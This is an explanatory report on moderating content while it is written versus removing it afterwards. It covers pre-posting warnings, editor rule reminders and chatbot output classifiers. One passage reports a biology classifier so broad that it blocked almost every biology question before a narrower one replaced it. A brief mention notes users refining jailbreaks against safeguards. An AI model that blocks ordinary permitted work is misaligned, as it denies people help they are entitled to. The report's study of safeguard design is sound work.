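# Intervening while content is being written versus removing it afterwards

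## What does it mean to intervene during writing or after it?

Content moderation means deciding which texts may appear on an online service and acting on those that break its rules. A composition-time intervention happens while a person is still writing a text or a language model is still generating one. Post-hoc removal deletes a finished text, such as a published comment or a chatbot's complete answer. Hiding is milder than removal. The service keeps the text in place but shows it to fewer people or to nobody, usually without telling its author.

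The legal scholar James Grimmelmann made this distinction in 2015 using two terms from the theory of regulation. Moderation *ex ante* prevents an unwanted contribution from appearing, while moderation *ex post* alters or removes it afterwards. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) presents this as one of four independent choices in Grimmelmann's scheme. The other three are whether humans or computers decide, whether they do so openly or secretly, and whether one central body or many scattered members hold the power. An automatic filter can therefore act before or after a contribution appears. Grimmelmann had communities of human authors in mind, where publication is a single event. A chatbot's answer often has no such event, because the first words reach the screen while the model is still producing the rest.

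### One reply on a platform

Suppose a user starts typing an insult in reply to a post that angers her. The earliest place for a filter is her own phone. *Key to Kindness* (2024) is about warnings in a mobile keyboard that appear beside a draft message before the user sends it.

The next opportunity to intervene comes when she tries to post. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a Twitter experiment in which clicking "Reply" could bring up a pre-posting warning, a message that asks the author to reconsider. The warning showed her the draft and let her edit it, delete it or post it unchanged. Nobody else could see the reply while she decided.

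A platform can also take the decision away from the author by holding the text until a moderator approves it. Judged by timing, this still counts as a composition-time intervention, even though the author has finished writing. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) gives the *New York Times* comment section as an example. The work takes so much labour that, even with algorithmic help, the newspaper opened comments only on top stories, for eight hours on weekdays. Several Wikipedia editions chose a gentler form, a software extension called FlaggedRevs. It records a newcomer's edit at once but keeps the public page at the last approved version until a trusted editor has checked the change.

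Tran and colleagues compared activity in 17 Wikipedia editions before and after the arrival of FlaggedRevs. The system kept low-quality edits out of public view very effectively. Grimmelmann had expected people who receive verdicts on their contributions to "learn to check themselves" before the next one, but Tran and colleagues found little evidence of this, as the quality of submissions did not measurably improve. Many editors had feared that participation would collapse. It did not, although there was some sign that users without accounts contributed less. The results suggest that holding edits for review can protect readers without teaching authors to submit better work, though the comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time.

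If no one holds the reply, it goes public. *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation* (2024) divides the moderation that can follow into post-moderation, in which the platform examines texts after publication, and reactive moderation, which starts only when a user reports one. Researchers mostly use "proactive" for action before publication, but a practitioner in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) explained that "'Proactive' in industry tends to mean getting rid of something before it's reported." A company's count of proactive removals may therefore consist mostly of posts that people had already read.

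The last step is to delete the reply, hide it or leave it alone. By then, other users may have read it and responded in the same way. An author can discover that her reply was deleted, but if it was hidden instead, she may keep posting to users who no longer see what she writes.

### One answer from a chatbot

A filter can stop a chatbot's answer before any of it is written by checking the prompt, the user's input to the language model. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the company's Azure OpenAI service, says that when a filter places a prompt in a forbidden category and severity, the service returns an error message instead of an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for the company's Claude chatbot, says its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document the user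 attached can also trigger one.

If the prompt passes, the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the notation of *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), the model chooses token *t<sub>i</sub>* based on the prompt and the earlier tokens, *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>*i*−1</sub>. The text written so far is called the prefix. A streaming classifier scores the prefix repeatedly as it grows and can end the answer midway. A full-response classifier scores the answer only after the last token is written.

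A provider can filter text after a model generates it but before the user sees it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that customers of Amazon's cloud service can choose between. In synchronous mode, the service holds back each chunk of the answer until the filter has scanned it, which slows the display. In asynchronous mode, it shows each chunk immediately and scans in the background, so the user may read inappropriate text before the filter blocks the rest. OpenAI can delay the whole answer while it runs further checks, but only when it suspects that a user is violating its policies. If the answer fails those checks, the user sees none of it.

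A service that checks the finished answer faces a starker version of the same choice. Li and colleagues point out that if the service displays text immediately, it shows users the harmful part before it can withdraw it, and if it waits, every user has to sit through the delay. When a customer has asked to receive the answer in one piece and Microsoft's filter catches it, Microsoft normally returns nothing. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error code that the customer's software has to look for.

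Action against the account comes last. OpenAI emails a warning to an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, and cuts off its access if they continue, usually after seven days. It can also block a single end user of that organisation's product. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. For the preceding half-year, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so the totals don't measure how many harmful answers the models gave.

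### The author and the model

A pre-posting warning and a streaming classifier use similar technology, but only the warning acts on a person who can respond to it. The author of the insulting reply may soften her words, drop the reply, post it out of spite or leave the platform. She may also write differently next week. When a classifier cuts off a language model's answer, the text ends there and the model is unchanged.

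Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for software developers, shows that stopping a response partway accomplishes little by itself. The developer's program receives the partial text along with a refusal signal, a category such as "cyber" and a one-line explanation. The program must then remove or rephrase the turn that caused the stop, because continuing the same conversation brings more refusals. Resending the same request to the same model also usually fails.

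Providing anything better than a truncated answer requires an additional component. In its own apps, Anthropic by default reruns many blocked requests on a less capable model and labels the answer with that model's name. A developer can also choose to run a separate round of training that uses a classifier's verdicts, as Li and colleagues did to make a model's later answers less harmful.

A chatbot user writes the prompt and the model writes the answer, so the filter affects the user only indirectly. The user may reword an innocent question or take it to another service. Users may also refine a jailbreak, an input designed to get an answer the safeguards should prevent. To deter such users and disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests in some categories even when it blocks them before any output. Evidence that warned authors become more civil is therefore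 at most a reason to ask whether chatbot users change their prompts, and gives no reason to expect a model to improve after it is stopped.

### Three things to count

The two paths can be compared on three quantities. *Harmful content produced* is the amount of rule-breaking text that people write or models generate. *Harmful content seen* is the amount that reaches readers, which on a platform grows with the size of the audience. *Acceptable content lost* is the amount of legitimate text that a filter deletes, cuts short or discourages.

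An intervention can change one of these without changing the others. Deleting a comment after an hour reduces what people see from then on, but the total produced falls only if authors behave differently afterwards. Amazon's two display modes can expose the user to different amounts of the same answer. The effect of exposure also differs between the two paths. An insult on a platform does more damage the more people read it, so the hours before deletion matter. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even if only the person who asked reads them, and the danger depends on how much of the answer that person received before it stopped.

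Lost acceptable content is the hardest to count because some of it is never written. For example, no classifier could flag the comments that *New York Times* readers would have written outside the eight hours when commenting was open. When people start a contribution and give up, researchers can use the completion rate, which is the share of started contributions that people publish.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

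Most of these filters depend on a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to break a rule. The operator sets a threshold, and any text that scores at or above it triggers a warning, a deletion or a stop. The table gives invented counts for 10,000 replies.

| | Breaks the rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,650 | 9,750 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

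The 50 acceptable replies that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 100 rule-breaking replies that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged texts that break the rule, here 200 of 250, or 80%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking texts that the classifier flags, here 200 of 300, or 67%. Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer texts of both kinds, which usually raises precision but can lower recall.

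Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose the same classifier moves, with the same error rates, to a calmer forum where only 30 replies in 10,000 break the rule. It catches about 20 of them and still flags about 51 acceptable replies, so its precision falls to roughly 28%. Precision in one setting is therefore a poor guide to precision in another. Recall can't be inferred from precision either. Before their experiment, Katsaros and colleagues had people label 1,929 replies that met the criteria for a warning, and 95% were judged toxic by a majority of labelers. That is high precision, but the sample contained no unflagged replies, so it cannot show how many offensive ones the classifier missed.

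The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Anthropic reasoned that a single serious misuse could be catastrophic, so it launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a biology classifier broad enough to block almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained, narrower classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

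When an answer is streamed, the classifier checks it repeatedly and has many chances to err. If each check had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly stopping an acceptable answer, and the checks were independent, 200 checks would stop it with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%. The true figure would be lower because successive prefixes share most of their words, so real checks are far from independent. The risk still grows with the answer's length. Li and colleagues let the operator require several harmful tokens before stopping an answer, which reduces false alarms but delays the stop.

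### How a study can show an effect

Testing a classifier mostly means using labelled texts to fill in a table like the one above. Testing whether an intervention changes people is harder, because the people who encounter a filter differ from those who do not.

A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning the intervention at random. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from the intervention. Katsaros and colleagues randomly assigned Twitter users to receive warnings or no warnings.

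Participants can ignore a warning. Comparing only those who heeded it with the unwarned group would bias the result, since people who take advice were probably milder to begin with. An intention-to-treat comparison keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they heeded the warning. It estimates the effect of a platform turning the feature on, which is usually smaller than the effect on people who heed the warning.

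Platforms rarely delete posts at random, but an automatic threshold can come close to random deletion. Suppose a platform deletes every comment that scores 0.90 or higher. Comments at 0.89 and 0.91 are nearly the same, and their authors are similar on average, but only the comments at 0.91 are deleted. Researchers can use a regression discontinuity design to check whether the authors' later behaviour jumps exactly at the threshold, and attribute any jump to the deletion. The inference fails if some other penalty starts at the same score, or if authors can keep their comments just below it. Even a valid result applies only to borderline comments, and the author of a threat that scores 0.99 may react quite differently.

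## Do warnings shown before posting reduce offensive messages?

Pre-posting warnings reduce offensive messages, although most people who see one send their draft unchanged. The best evidence is the Twitter experiment by Katsaros and colleagues, in which users who received warnings sent about 6% fewer offensive replies than users who did not. Trials on news sites and on Reddit also suggest a reduction, but they were smaller or less fully reported.

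### The Twitter experiment

The experiment ran for six weeks, from 26 February to 8 April 2021. Users entered it when they wrote an eligible draft, meaning a reply that met Twitter's conditions for a warning. The reply had to be in English, answer somebody else's tweet, and reach a preset score from a classifier that Twitter had trained to recognise threats, descriptions of physical harm, sexual harassment and attacks on individuals. Nobody received more than two warnings a day.

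Twitter randomly assigned users to a warning group or a control group when they wrote their first eligible draft. The 109,501 users in the warning group saw a warning and could then edit, delete or send the draft, while the 109,551 in the control group never saw one. All 219,052 participants had therefore written at least one reply that the classifier scored as offensive. Most (63%) wrote only one eligible draft in the six weeks, while 8% wrote five or more.

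| Average per user | Control group | Warning group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent | 6.20 | 5.80 | −6.4% |
| All replies sent | 198.79 | 201.47 | +1.3% (not significant) |
| Tweets deleted after posting | 17.96 | 18.02 | +0.3% (not significant) |

If warnings had no effect, a difference in offensive replies as large as this one would occur in about one in ten million experiments. Warned users sent slightly more replies overall than the control group, and the margin of error rules out a drop in total replies of more than about 1%.

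Katsaros and colleagues also expected warned users to delete fewer tweets, on the theory that people often post in anger and regret it. They found no such change, but the test was too imprecise for that result to mean much. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, was 0.41 deletions per user. The arithmetic below suggests that warnings stopped or cleaned up only about 0.3 replies per user. Even if users would otherwise have deleted all of those replies later, the experiment could easily have missed the effect.

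Users sent 69% of the warned replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. When the researchers compared 100 revised replies with the original drafts, they judged 37% less offensive, 60% just as offensive (often because the user had only disguised a swear word) and 3% more offensive. Outside labelers also read 1,113 revised replies without seeing the originals, and a majority found 34% of them inoffensive. Inoffensive revisions therefore made up about 7% of all warned replies (34% of 22%). Adding the 9% that were cancelled, roughly 16% of warnings ended with the user either cancelling the reply or sending an inoffensive revision.

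By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, nearly three quarters of the reduction in offensive replies came from what people did with the drafts they were warned about, and the rest came from writing fewer eligible drafts later. The warning group wrote 212,848 eligible drafts, or about 1.94 per user, and the control group wrote 226,095, or about 2.06. If 16% of the warning group's drafts did not lead to an offensive reply, that removes 0.16 × 1.94 ≈ 0.31 offensive replies per user. Writing fewer eligible drafts removes another 0.12. The total of 0.43 is close to the observed drop of 0.40.

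Control users sent 6.20 offensive replies each but wrote only 2.06 eligible drafts, even though Twitter used the same score threshold for both counts. The daily cap explains some of this gap among the heaviest offenders, but Katsaros and colleagues do not account for the rest. If warnings reached only about a third of offensive replies, they had a larger effect where they appeared than the headline figure suggests, because a drop of 0.43 from 2.06 is about a fifth.

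All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company paid for the study. In its announcement, Twitter described the study as covering more than 200,000 prompts in late 2021, but the paper's figure refers to users and its dates are in the spring.

### What warned users wrote later

The experiment offers some evidence that people learned from the warnings. Twitter counted a draft as eligible before its author saw any warning about it, so a fall in eligible drafts reflects a change in what people typed before that warning. The next table shows how many users in each group wrote at least two, three, four or five eligible drafts.

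| Eligible drafts written | Control group | Warning group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 41,532 | 39,731 | −4.3% |
| At least 3 | 21,979 | 20,164 | −8.3% |
| At least 4 | 13,885 | 12,294 | −11.5% |
| At least 5 | 9,450 | 8,232 | −12.9% |

In their discussion, Katsaros and colleagues put the last difference at 20%, but their own counts give 12.9%.

The gap widens because small effects accumulate, not because each warning works better than the one before. Among users who had written one eligible draft, those in the warning group were 4.3% less likely than controls to write a second. Among users who had written two, they were 4.1% less likely to write a third. The figures for the fourth and fifth drafts are 3.5% and 1.6%. The additional effect seems to shrink with each step, but the later comparisons are less reliable because users who reach a fourth offensive draft differ from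 those who stop at one.

Some users may have learned which words set off the warning, so a drop in eligible drafts does not necessarily mean that people wrote more civilly. Twitter also did not switch the warnings off and keep counting, so the experiment cannot show whether users would stay restrained without them.

The warnings may also have affected people who never saw them. Katsaros and colleagues looked at how users outside the experiment answered the eligible replies that participants posted. In the warning group, 2.9% of those answers were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the control group, which they calculate as a 5.8% decrease (p = 0.02). This effect is plausible because people tend to answer insults with insults, but the evidence is much weaker than for the main result. Warned users had already cancelled some of their replies, so random assignment no longer ensured that the replies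 posted by the two groups were comparable.

### Warnings on news sites

OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for publishers, had tried something similar a year earlier with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Its system ran every submitted comment through a moderation algorithm that included Jigsaw's Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores how toxic a text is. If the algorithm flagged a comment, the commenter saw a message suggesting that they look at it again. They could edit the comment once or post it anyway and accept the outcome.

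On OpenWeb, a comment could be rejected if the user ignored the warning, whereas Twitter published the reply anyway. OpenWeb users therefore had a practical reason to edit as well as a moral one.

*OpenWeb tests the impact of "nudges" in online discussions* (Simon) describes a trial that began in May 2020 on sites including AOL, Salon, Newsweek and Sky Sports. The trial covered more than 50,000 users and 400,000 comments, and half of the traffic received warnings. Of the users who saw a warning, 34% edited the comment, 36% posted it unchanged, 12% gave up and 18% tried to post it again by another route. Of the edited comments, 54% were published or passed to a human moderator instead of being rejected automatically.

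By that measure, about 18% of OpenWeb's warnings led to an acceptable edit, compared with 7% of Twitter's. The threat of rejection may explain much of the difference, but the standards also differ. Twitter's figure includes only revised replies that human readers found inoffensive, whereas OpenWeb counted any edit that got past automatic rejection, including comments a moderator might still have refused.

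OpenWeb's comparison between the two groups is harder to interpret. The approval rate, the share of submitted comments that the site approved, was 2% to 4% higher among users who received warnings. Simon gives no margins of error and does not say whether these are percentages or percentage points. The approval rate can also rise without anyone writing more politely. Suppose a site would approve 90 of 100 comments, but the author of one of the other ten decides not to submit it. The approval rate rises from 90% to 90.9% (90 of 99), and readers see the same 90 comments.

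Warnings did not appear to drive users away. Simon reports that users who received them were on average 3.25% more likely to return. However, OpenWeb sells the warning feature to publishers and chose which results to publish.

The company then extended the warnings to 41 publishers. Lang, in *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”*, reports that 1.9 million comments received a warning in January 2021. About the same share of users edited their comments as before (33%), but the share who gave up rose from 12% to 21%. Lang suggests that the friction put off trolls, spammers and people having a bad day. It may equally have put off people whose comments were fine, and without a control group we can't tell how many comments of either sort the sites lost.

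In *The AI Referee*, Kernell and Noh (2026) examined 39 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest online news source, from before and after the site introduced two automated systems for flagging incivility. The share of uncivil comments fell after each system was introduced, among both frequent and occasional commenters. The total number of comments fell after the first system and rose after the second. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence about pre-posting warnings than a randomised trial would be, and flagging a comment may differ from asking its author to reconsider a draft.

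### Feedback while the author is typing

Twitter and OpenWeb showed their warnings only when the user tried to post. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) tested ConvoWizard, a tool that responds while the user is still writing and takes the preceding conversation into account. It is a browser extension for ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for good-faith debate.

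ConvoWizard relies on a model called CRAFT, which reads a conversation and estimates the probability that the next comment will be uncivil. When the user clicks "reply", the tool calculates this risk for the existing comments *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>*n*</sub>:

*S*<sub>context</sub> = CRAFT(*c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>*n*</sub>)

If the result is above 0.55, a red box warns her that the conversation is tense. Every five seconds after that, the tool adds her unfinished reply *r* to the conversation and calculates the risk again:

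*S*<sub>reply</sub> = CRAFT(*c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>*n*</sub>, *r*)

A second box turns red if the risk score with the user's draft included (*S*<sub>reply</sub>) is higher than the score for the conversation so far (*S*<sub>context</sub>). It turns green if the conversation was already tense and the draft lowers the risk. The color indicates whether the reply is likely to provoke an uncivil response, which a polite but cutting remark can do as well as a swear word.

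Forty-seven people used ConvoWizard for a month and completed a survey. Fourteen of them also finished a two-month experiment in which the tool was randomly on or off for each discussion thread. The researchers then paired 334 replies written with the tool with 334 written without it, so that both replies in a pair had the same author and came from conversations of similar risk.

In tense conversations, people spent an average of 189.5 seconds on a reply when they saw warnings and 174.2 seconds when they did not, an increase of 9%. Questions made up 20.4% of their sentences with warnings and 15.3% without. The estimated risk tended to rise as people wrote without the warning tool, ConvoWizard, and to fall as they wrote with it, but both trends were very weak (the correlations between writing time and risk were 0.05 and −0.06). In calm conversations, the risk fell as people wrote in either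 case, but it fell more consistently without ConvoWizard.

A falling score is also weak evidence that a reply became calmer, because participants were watching the score as they wrote. One "kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." That reply may well be gentler, or the model may only have scored it lower. Chang and colleagues did not test whether the conversations ended more civilly, and they present the numerical results as leads for larger studies. The volunteers were probably more interested in civility than the average user. However, the experiment may understate the effect, since anyone who learned from the warnings could apply the lesson in threads where the tool was off.

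Just over half of participants (54.3%) thought the tool had kept them from posting a comment they would have regretted. This figure is based on their own impressions rather than a count of regretted comments.

### Do warnings wear off?

Warnings shown before posting reduced offensive replies on Twitter. Users cancelled 11% of replies after their first warning. As they received more warnings, they became less likely to cancel or revise a reply and more likely to send it as written.

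Frequent offenders were open to persuasion at first and became less so as the warnings continued. Only people who keep writing offensive drafts receive a fifth warning, so Katsaros and colleagues checked whether this decline arose because such people had never cared about the first. They grouped users by the total number of eligible drafts they wrote. At the first warning the groups behaved much alike, with a cancellation rate of 11% both for users who received one warning and for users who received five or more. Within each group, people then grew more likely to send their replies unchanged with further warnings.

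Habituation is the obvious explanation, and the researchers recommend periodically changing the wording and design of warnings. They also mention the more hopeful possibility that warned users begin to hold back impulsive insults before typing them, so the drafts that still trigger a warning are increasingly ones they mean to send. The decline in eligible drafts fits this account, but Twitter tested only one version of the warning, so the two explanations can't be distinguished from the data.

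OpenWeb reports the opposite trend. Lang writes that on the sites in OpenWeb's original trial, the share of users who edited their comments grew between May 2020 and January 2021, while the shares who ignored the warning or reposted fell. The two findings are compatible because Katsaros and colleagues followed the same people from one warning to the next, whereas Lang compares everyone warned in one month with everyone warned in another. If stubborn users left the sites, the remaining users would look more responsive even if nobody had changed. OpenWeb also kept adjusting its messages in response to users' behavior, and Simon reports that clearer feedback with an explicit call to action made users 10% to 20% more likely to act.

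Repeated warnings do more damage when people distrust them. Some ConvoWizard users stopped paying attention to the tool because it seemed to flag tension everywhere, and one admitted to ignoring feedback that kept changing, probably including some that would have helped. Chang and colleagues cite an argument by Taylor and others that people ignore any intervention that appears in every conversation, since most conversations don't need one. This is a good reason to warn rarely, but it also limits what warnings can achieve, because a system that warns rarely will leave many offensive drafts unflagged.

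### Messages shown at other times

A platform could avoid the classifier by showing everybody a message on arrival. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) tested seven such messages on 4,081 Americans. Before entering a simulated Facebook newsfeed, participants read advice such as to consider what other people would do or to let their negative emotions cool. A control group read nothing. Everyone then scrolled through 14 posts, which other people had rated for harmfulness, and could react, comment or share.

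None of the messages significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. For the most harmful posts, the researchers' model predicts 1.15 acts of engagement per ten posts without a message and 1.14 with the message about what others do. The same message raised engagement with the most harmless posts from 1.65 to 2.77 per ten.

This result does not contradict the Twitter experiment, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Celadin and colleagues measured engagement with other people's posts, including angry reactions and critical comments, so a participant who rebuked a racist post would count as engaging with harmful content. Their experiment found that general advice on entry did not make people leave harmful posts alone, but this result does not show whether such advice would make them write fewer insults.

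Rules posted where people are about to comment have done better. Matias (2019) placed a short comment stating the community's rules at the top of discussions in r/science, a large Reddit forum. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan report in *The Language of Approval* (2026) that the share of first-time commenters who complied with the rules rose by about 8.4 percentage points, and newcomers' participation rose by about 70%. Newcomers often don't know what a forum expects, so a reminder can inform them, whereas a Twitter user about to insult someone presumably already knows that it is rude.

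Another message to newcomers, a single screen of guidelines shown to people joining the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, reduced the number of comments members reported for review. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) attributes this finding to Kim and others.

Prompts that encourage curiosity may also make posts slightly less toxic. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues, 2026), 2,282 Americans spent 15 minutes discussing energy and climate on a purpose-built app where the other accounts were AI bots. One group received welcome instructions to "spark curiosity". Another received the same instructions and a text box with the prompt "What are you curious about?" instead of "What's on your mind?". Both groups wrote slightly less toxic posts than the control group, averaging about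 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043. Toxicity in comments on others' posts did not change significantly, which seriously limits the use of these prompts for reducing insults, since insults are usually aimed at someone. The altered text box added little to the effect of the instructions. Both groups also wrote fewer comments than the control group, about 4.1 per person instead of 4.6.

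Intervening after an offensive comment has had disappointing results so far, even with messages far more elaborate than a warning. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven Reddit communities to invite people whose toxic comments moderators had removed to talk with an AI chatbot. The experiment had 893 participants, and different chatbots told stories, appealed to group norms or encouraged reflection. About a fifth of participants reflected on their behaviour to some degree, and some expressed remorse. But over the following month, participants' toxic behaviour did not differ significantly from that of a control group. The studies differ too much to show whether a one-line warning before posting works better than a long conversation afterwards. Among other differences, they recruited different people and could detect different sizes of effect, with Twitter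 needing more than 200,000 users to measure a 6% reduction precisely.

### Offering the author better words

A warning leaves the author to find a milder wording, which the Twitter results show people often fail or decline to do. A language model can suggest one. *Chatbots can improve online political debate*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, describes a 2023 experiment in which 1,574 people with differing views discussed US gun control in an online chat. Before a participant sent a message, GPT-3 proposed a different wording based on the conversation. Participants accepted two thirds of the suggestions. The article reports that the suggestions reduced divisiveness and improved the quality of the conversations without changing people's views on policy. The participants were recruited for an arranged discussion, so their willingness to accept help is weak evidence of how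 people would respond during a real quarrel.

*Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a tool for software developers' forums that explains to an author why her draft is offensive and offers several milder versions. She may still choose the original, but the tool then informs the moderators, and the site may withhold the comment by default. As with OpenWeb's system, the author chooses her words, and publication depends on her choice.

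Another approach is to help people understand the person they are answering. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation*, Su, Zierau and colleagues (2025) asked participants to reply to a strongly worded post against abortion. After drafting a reply, some saw an automated breakdown of the emotions in the post, with advice on responding to its author. Their final comments scored lower for hate speech than those of a control group that saw no analysis. The reduction came from the women, while the men's scores rose slightly. The result is fragile because the researchers excluded 58 of the 161 people they recruited, mostly for failing to recall correctly what information they had received. They did this after assigning people to groups, so the groups may no longer have been comparable among the remaining 103.

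AI help with drafts can also make a discussion worse for its readers. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 680 Americans, in groups of five, discussed pets, the health benefits of oats and universal basic income. Some groups could request feedback on a draft, some could choose from AI-written replies, and others had a chatbot or suggested conversation openers. None of these tools targeted offensive language. All of them led people to write longer comments and increased the number of "dislike" reactions. People in the groups with the feedback tool also rated the replies they received lower than people in groups without AI did. Participants often described the AI's contributions as generic or robotic. A platform that offers ready-made polite wording could therefore reduce insults but make conversations less enjoyable.

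## Do rule reminders in the editor produce more acceptable contributions?

Reminding people of a specific rule while they write leads more of them to follow it. In a large Reddit experiment, such reminders cut the number of removed posts by about a quarter and slightly increased the number that stayed up. On Wikipedia, a similar reminder led newcomers to add many more sources, but some people abandoned their edits instead of finding a source.

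Most of the rules in these experiments don't concern insults. Reddit's r/AskReddit, a forum for questions, requires every title to end with a question mark. Another Reddit forum, r/relationshipadvice, requires posters to state the age and gender of both people involved. Newcomers can easily break such rules without knowing they exist.

### How Post Guidance works

Reddit consists of more than 100,000 communities, each with its own volunteer moderators and its own rules. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested a feature that lets those moderators apply their rules to a post while its author is still drafting it. A Post Guidance rule has three parts:

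| Part | What it settles | The r/AskReddit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | What Reddit looks for in the draft | The title does not end with a question mark |
| Trigger | When Reddit looks | Whenever the author changes the title |
| Intervention | What Reddit does | It explains the rule and blocks the post |

In the version the researchers tested, a condition could only be a list of keywords or a regular expression, which is a pattern of characters. The pattern for the question-mark rule is `\?$`, which matches a question mark at the end of the text. Moderators could show the author a message, block the post until the author fixed it, or do both. Some communities used the feature to stop people from posting a bare web address as a title. When authors typed words related to tech support, another rule warned them that the community did not allow such questions.

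### The Reddit experiment

The experiment ran in 33 Reddit communities in the summer of 2023. Reddit enrolled 97,616 people when they first opened the form for writing a post in one of these communities, and randomly turned Post Guidance on for half of these people. The researchers then followed each person's activity in that community for 28 days.

| | Control group | Guided group | Difference per user |
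|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 | |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 | −13.0% |
| Posts left standing | 23,268 | 24,527 | +5.8% |

Guided users abandoned more of their drafts than the control group did (42.3% against 37.4%) but lost fewer of the posts they submitted (47.3% against 56.5%). The second effect outweighed the first, so more of their posts survived. The evidence for that gain is fairly weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 11.2%, and the counts in the table imply a gain of 5.3% instead of the 5.8% that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a post had to stay up 24 or 72 hours to count as surviving.

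The effect on automatic removals is much clearer. Many communities use AutoModerator, a tool that removes or flags posts according to rules that moderators write. It removed 34.9% fewer contributions from guided users. Other users also reported guided users' posts 9.4% less often. Moderators review both the removals and the reports, so the feature probably saved them work.

Removals by human moderators rose by an estimated 2.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the guidance kept some bad posts from reaching moderators but also helped some users get bad posts past the automatic rules, leaving moderators to catch them.

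Guided users received 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes on their posts than the control group. These estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for comments runs from 8.2% to 52.9%. They may also overstate what a community would gain by giving the feature to everyone. Posts from the two groups competed for the same readers, so guided users may have drawn some of the extra attention away from the control group.

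Horta Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that people whose posts succeeded would become more involved in the community. Guided users instead visited on 1.4% fewer days and contributed on 2.0% fewer, although neither difference was statistically significant. One possible reason is that users notice at once when they cannot submit a draft, but often don't notice when a moderator removes their post, and carry on as if it had succeeded.

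Among people who submitted at least one post, guided users contributed on 29.5% more days than the control group. This comparison is misleading, because guidance probably put some of the less committed users off posting altogether. The comparison leaves those users out of the guided group but keeps similar users in the control group. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be biased but say they could not think of a particular factor that would undermine it, though this selection effect could.

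### Guidance with removal against removal alone

Of the experiments on human authors described so far, this one comes closest to directly comparing the two stages of moderation. Both groups posted in the same communities and faced the same AutoModerator and human moderators after posting, but only one group received guidance while writing. The main outcome in the Twitter experiment was a classifier's score, so that experiment could not show whether warnings reduced the number of replies that somebody later had to remove.

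Posts in the guided group could still be removed, so the comparison shows that adding guidance to an existing system of removal leaves less to remove. It does not test guidance against removal. A community that adopted guidance and stopped removing posts might see very different results, especially from people who break the rules on purpose.

Much of the benefit may come from moving rules from AutoModerator to the drafting stage. The ratio of surviving posts with guidance to surviving posts without it was about 20% higher in communities where AutoModerator had previously acted on more than 8% of posts than in others. It was 11% higher in communities with more than seven Post Guidance rules. However, these communities chose how to moderate and may differ in other ways that explain the larger gains.

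The setting also limits how far the results apply. All 33 communities had agreed to take part, and Reddit employees helped some of the moderators improve the rules. The experiment covered only the desktop site. Two of the four researchers worked for Reddit.

### Wikipedia's Reference Check

Wikipedia offers a similar test with a more demanding rule. Its editors often undo new text that has no source. Reference Check, a feature of Wikipedia's visual editor, asks newcomers for a source when they try to publish. Its first version appeared if they had added more than 50 characters of new text without a reference. They could add one, or decline and give a reason.

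*Reference Check AB Test Analysis* (Neisler, 2024) reports a randomised test on 11 Wikipedias, including the Arabic, French, Spanish and Chinese editions. The test ran from 18 February to 4 April 2024 and covered people without accounts and account holders with at most 100 edits. Neisler is a data scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and developed the feature being tested.

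In the test group, 42.4% of new-content edits included a new reference and survived for 48 hours, compared with 19.0% in the control group. This is close to an intention-to-treat comparison, since it includes edits that never triggered the check. But it counts only published edits, so it leaves out anyone who gave up before publishing.

To study reverts, Neisler compared edits where the check appeared with control edits that would have triggered it. The revert rate fell from 25.6% to 23.4%. Splitting those edits by whether they included a new reference produces an odd pattern:

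| Share reverted within 48 hours | Control group | Check shown |
|---|---|---|
| Edits without a new reference | 26.7% of 8,454 | 29.1% of 4,986 |
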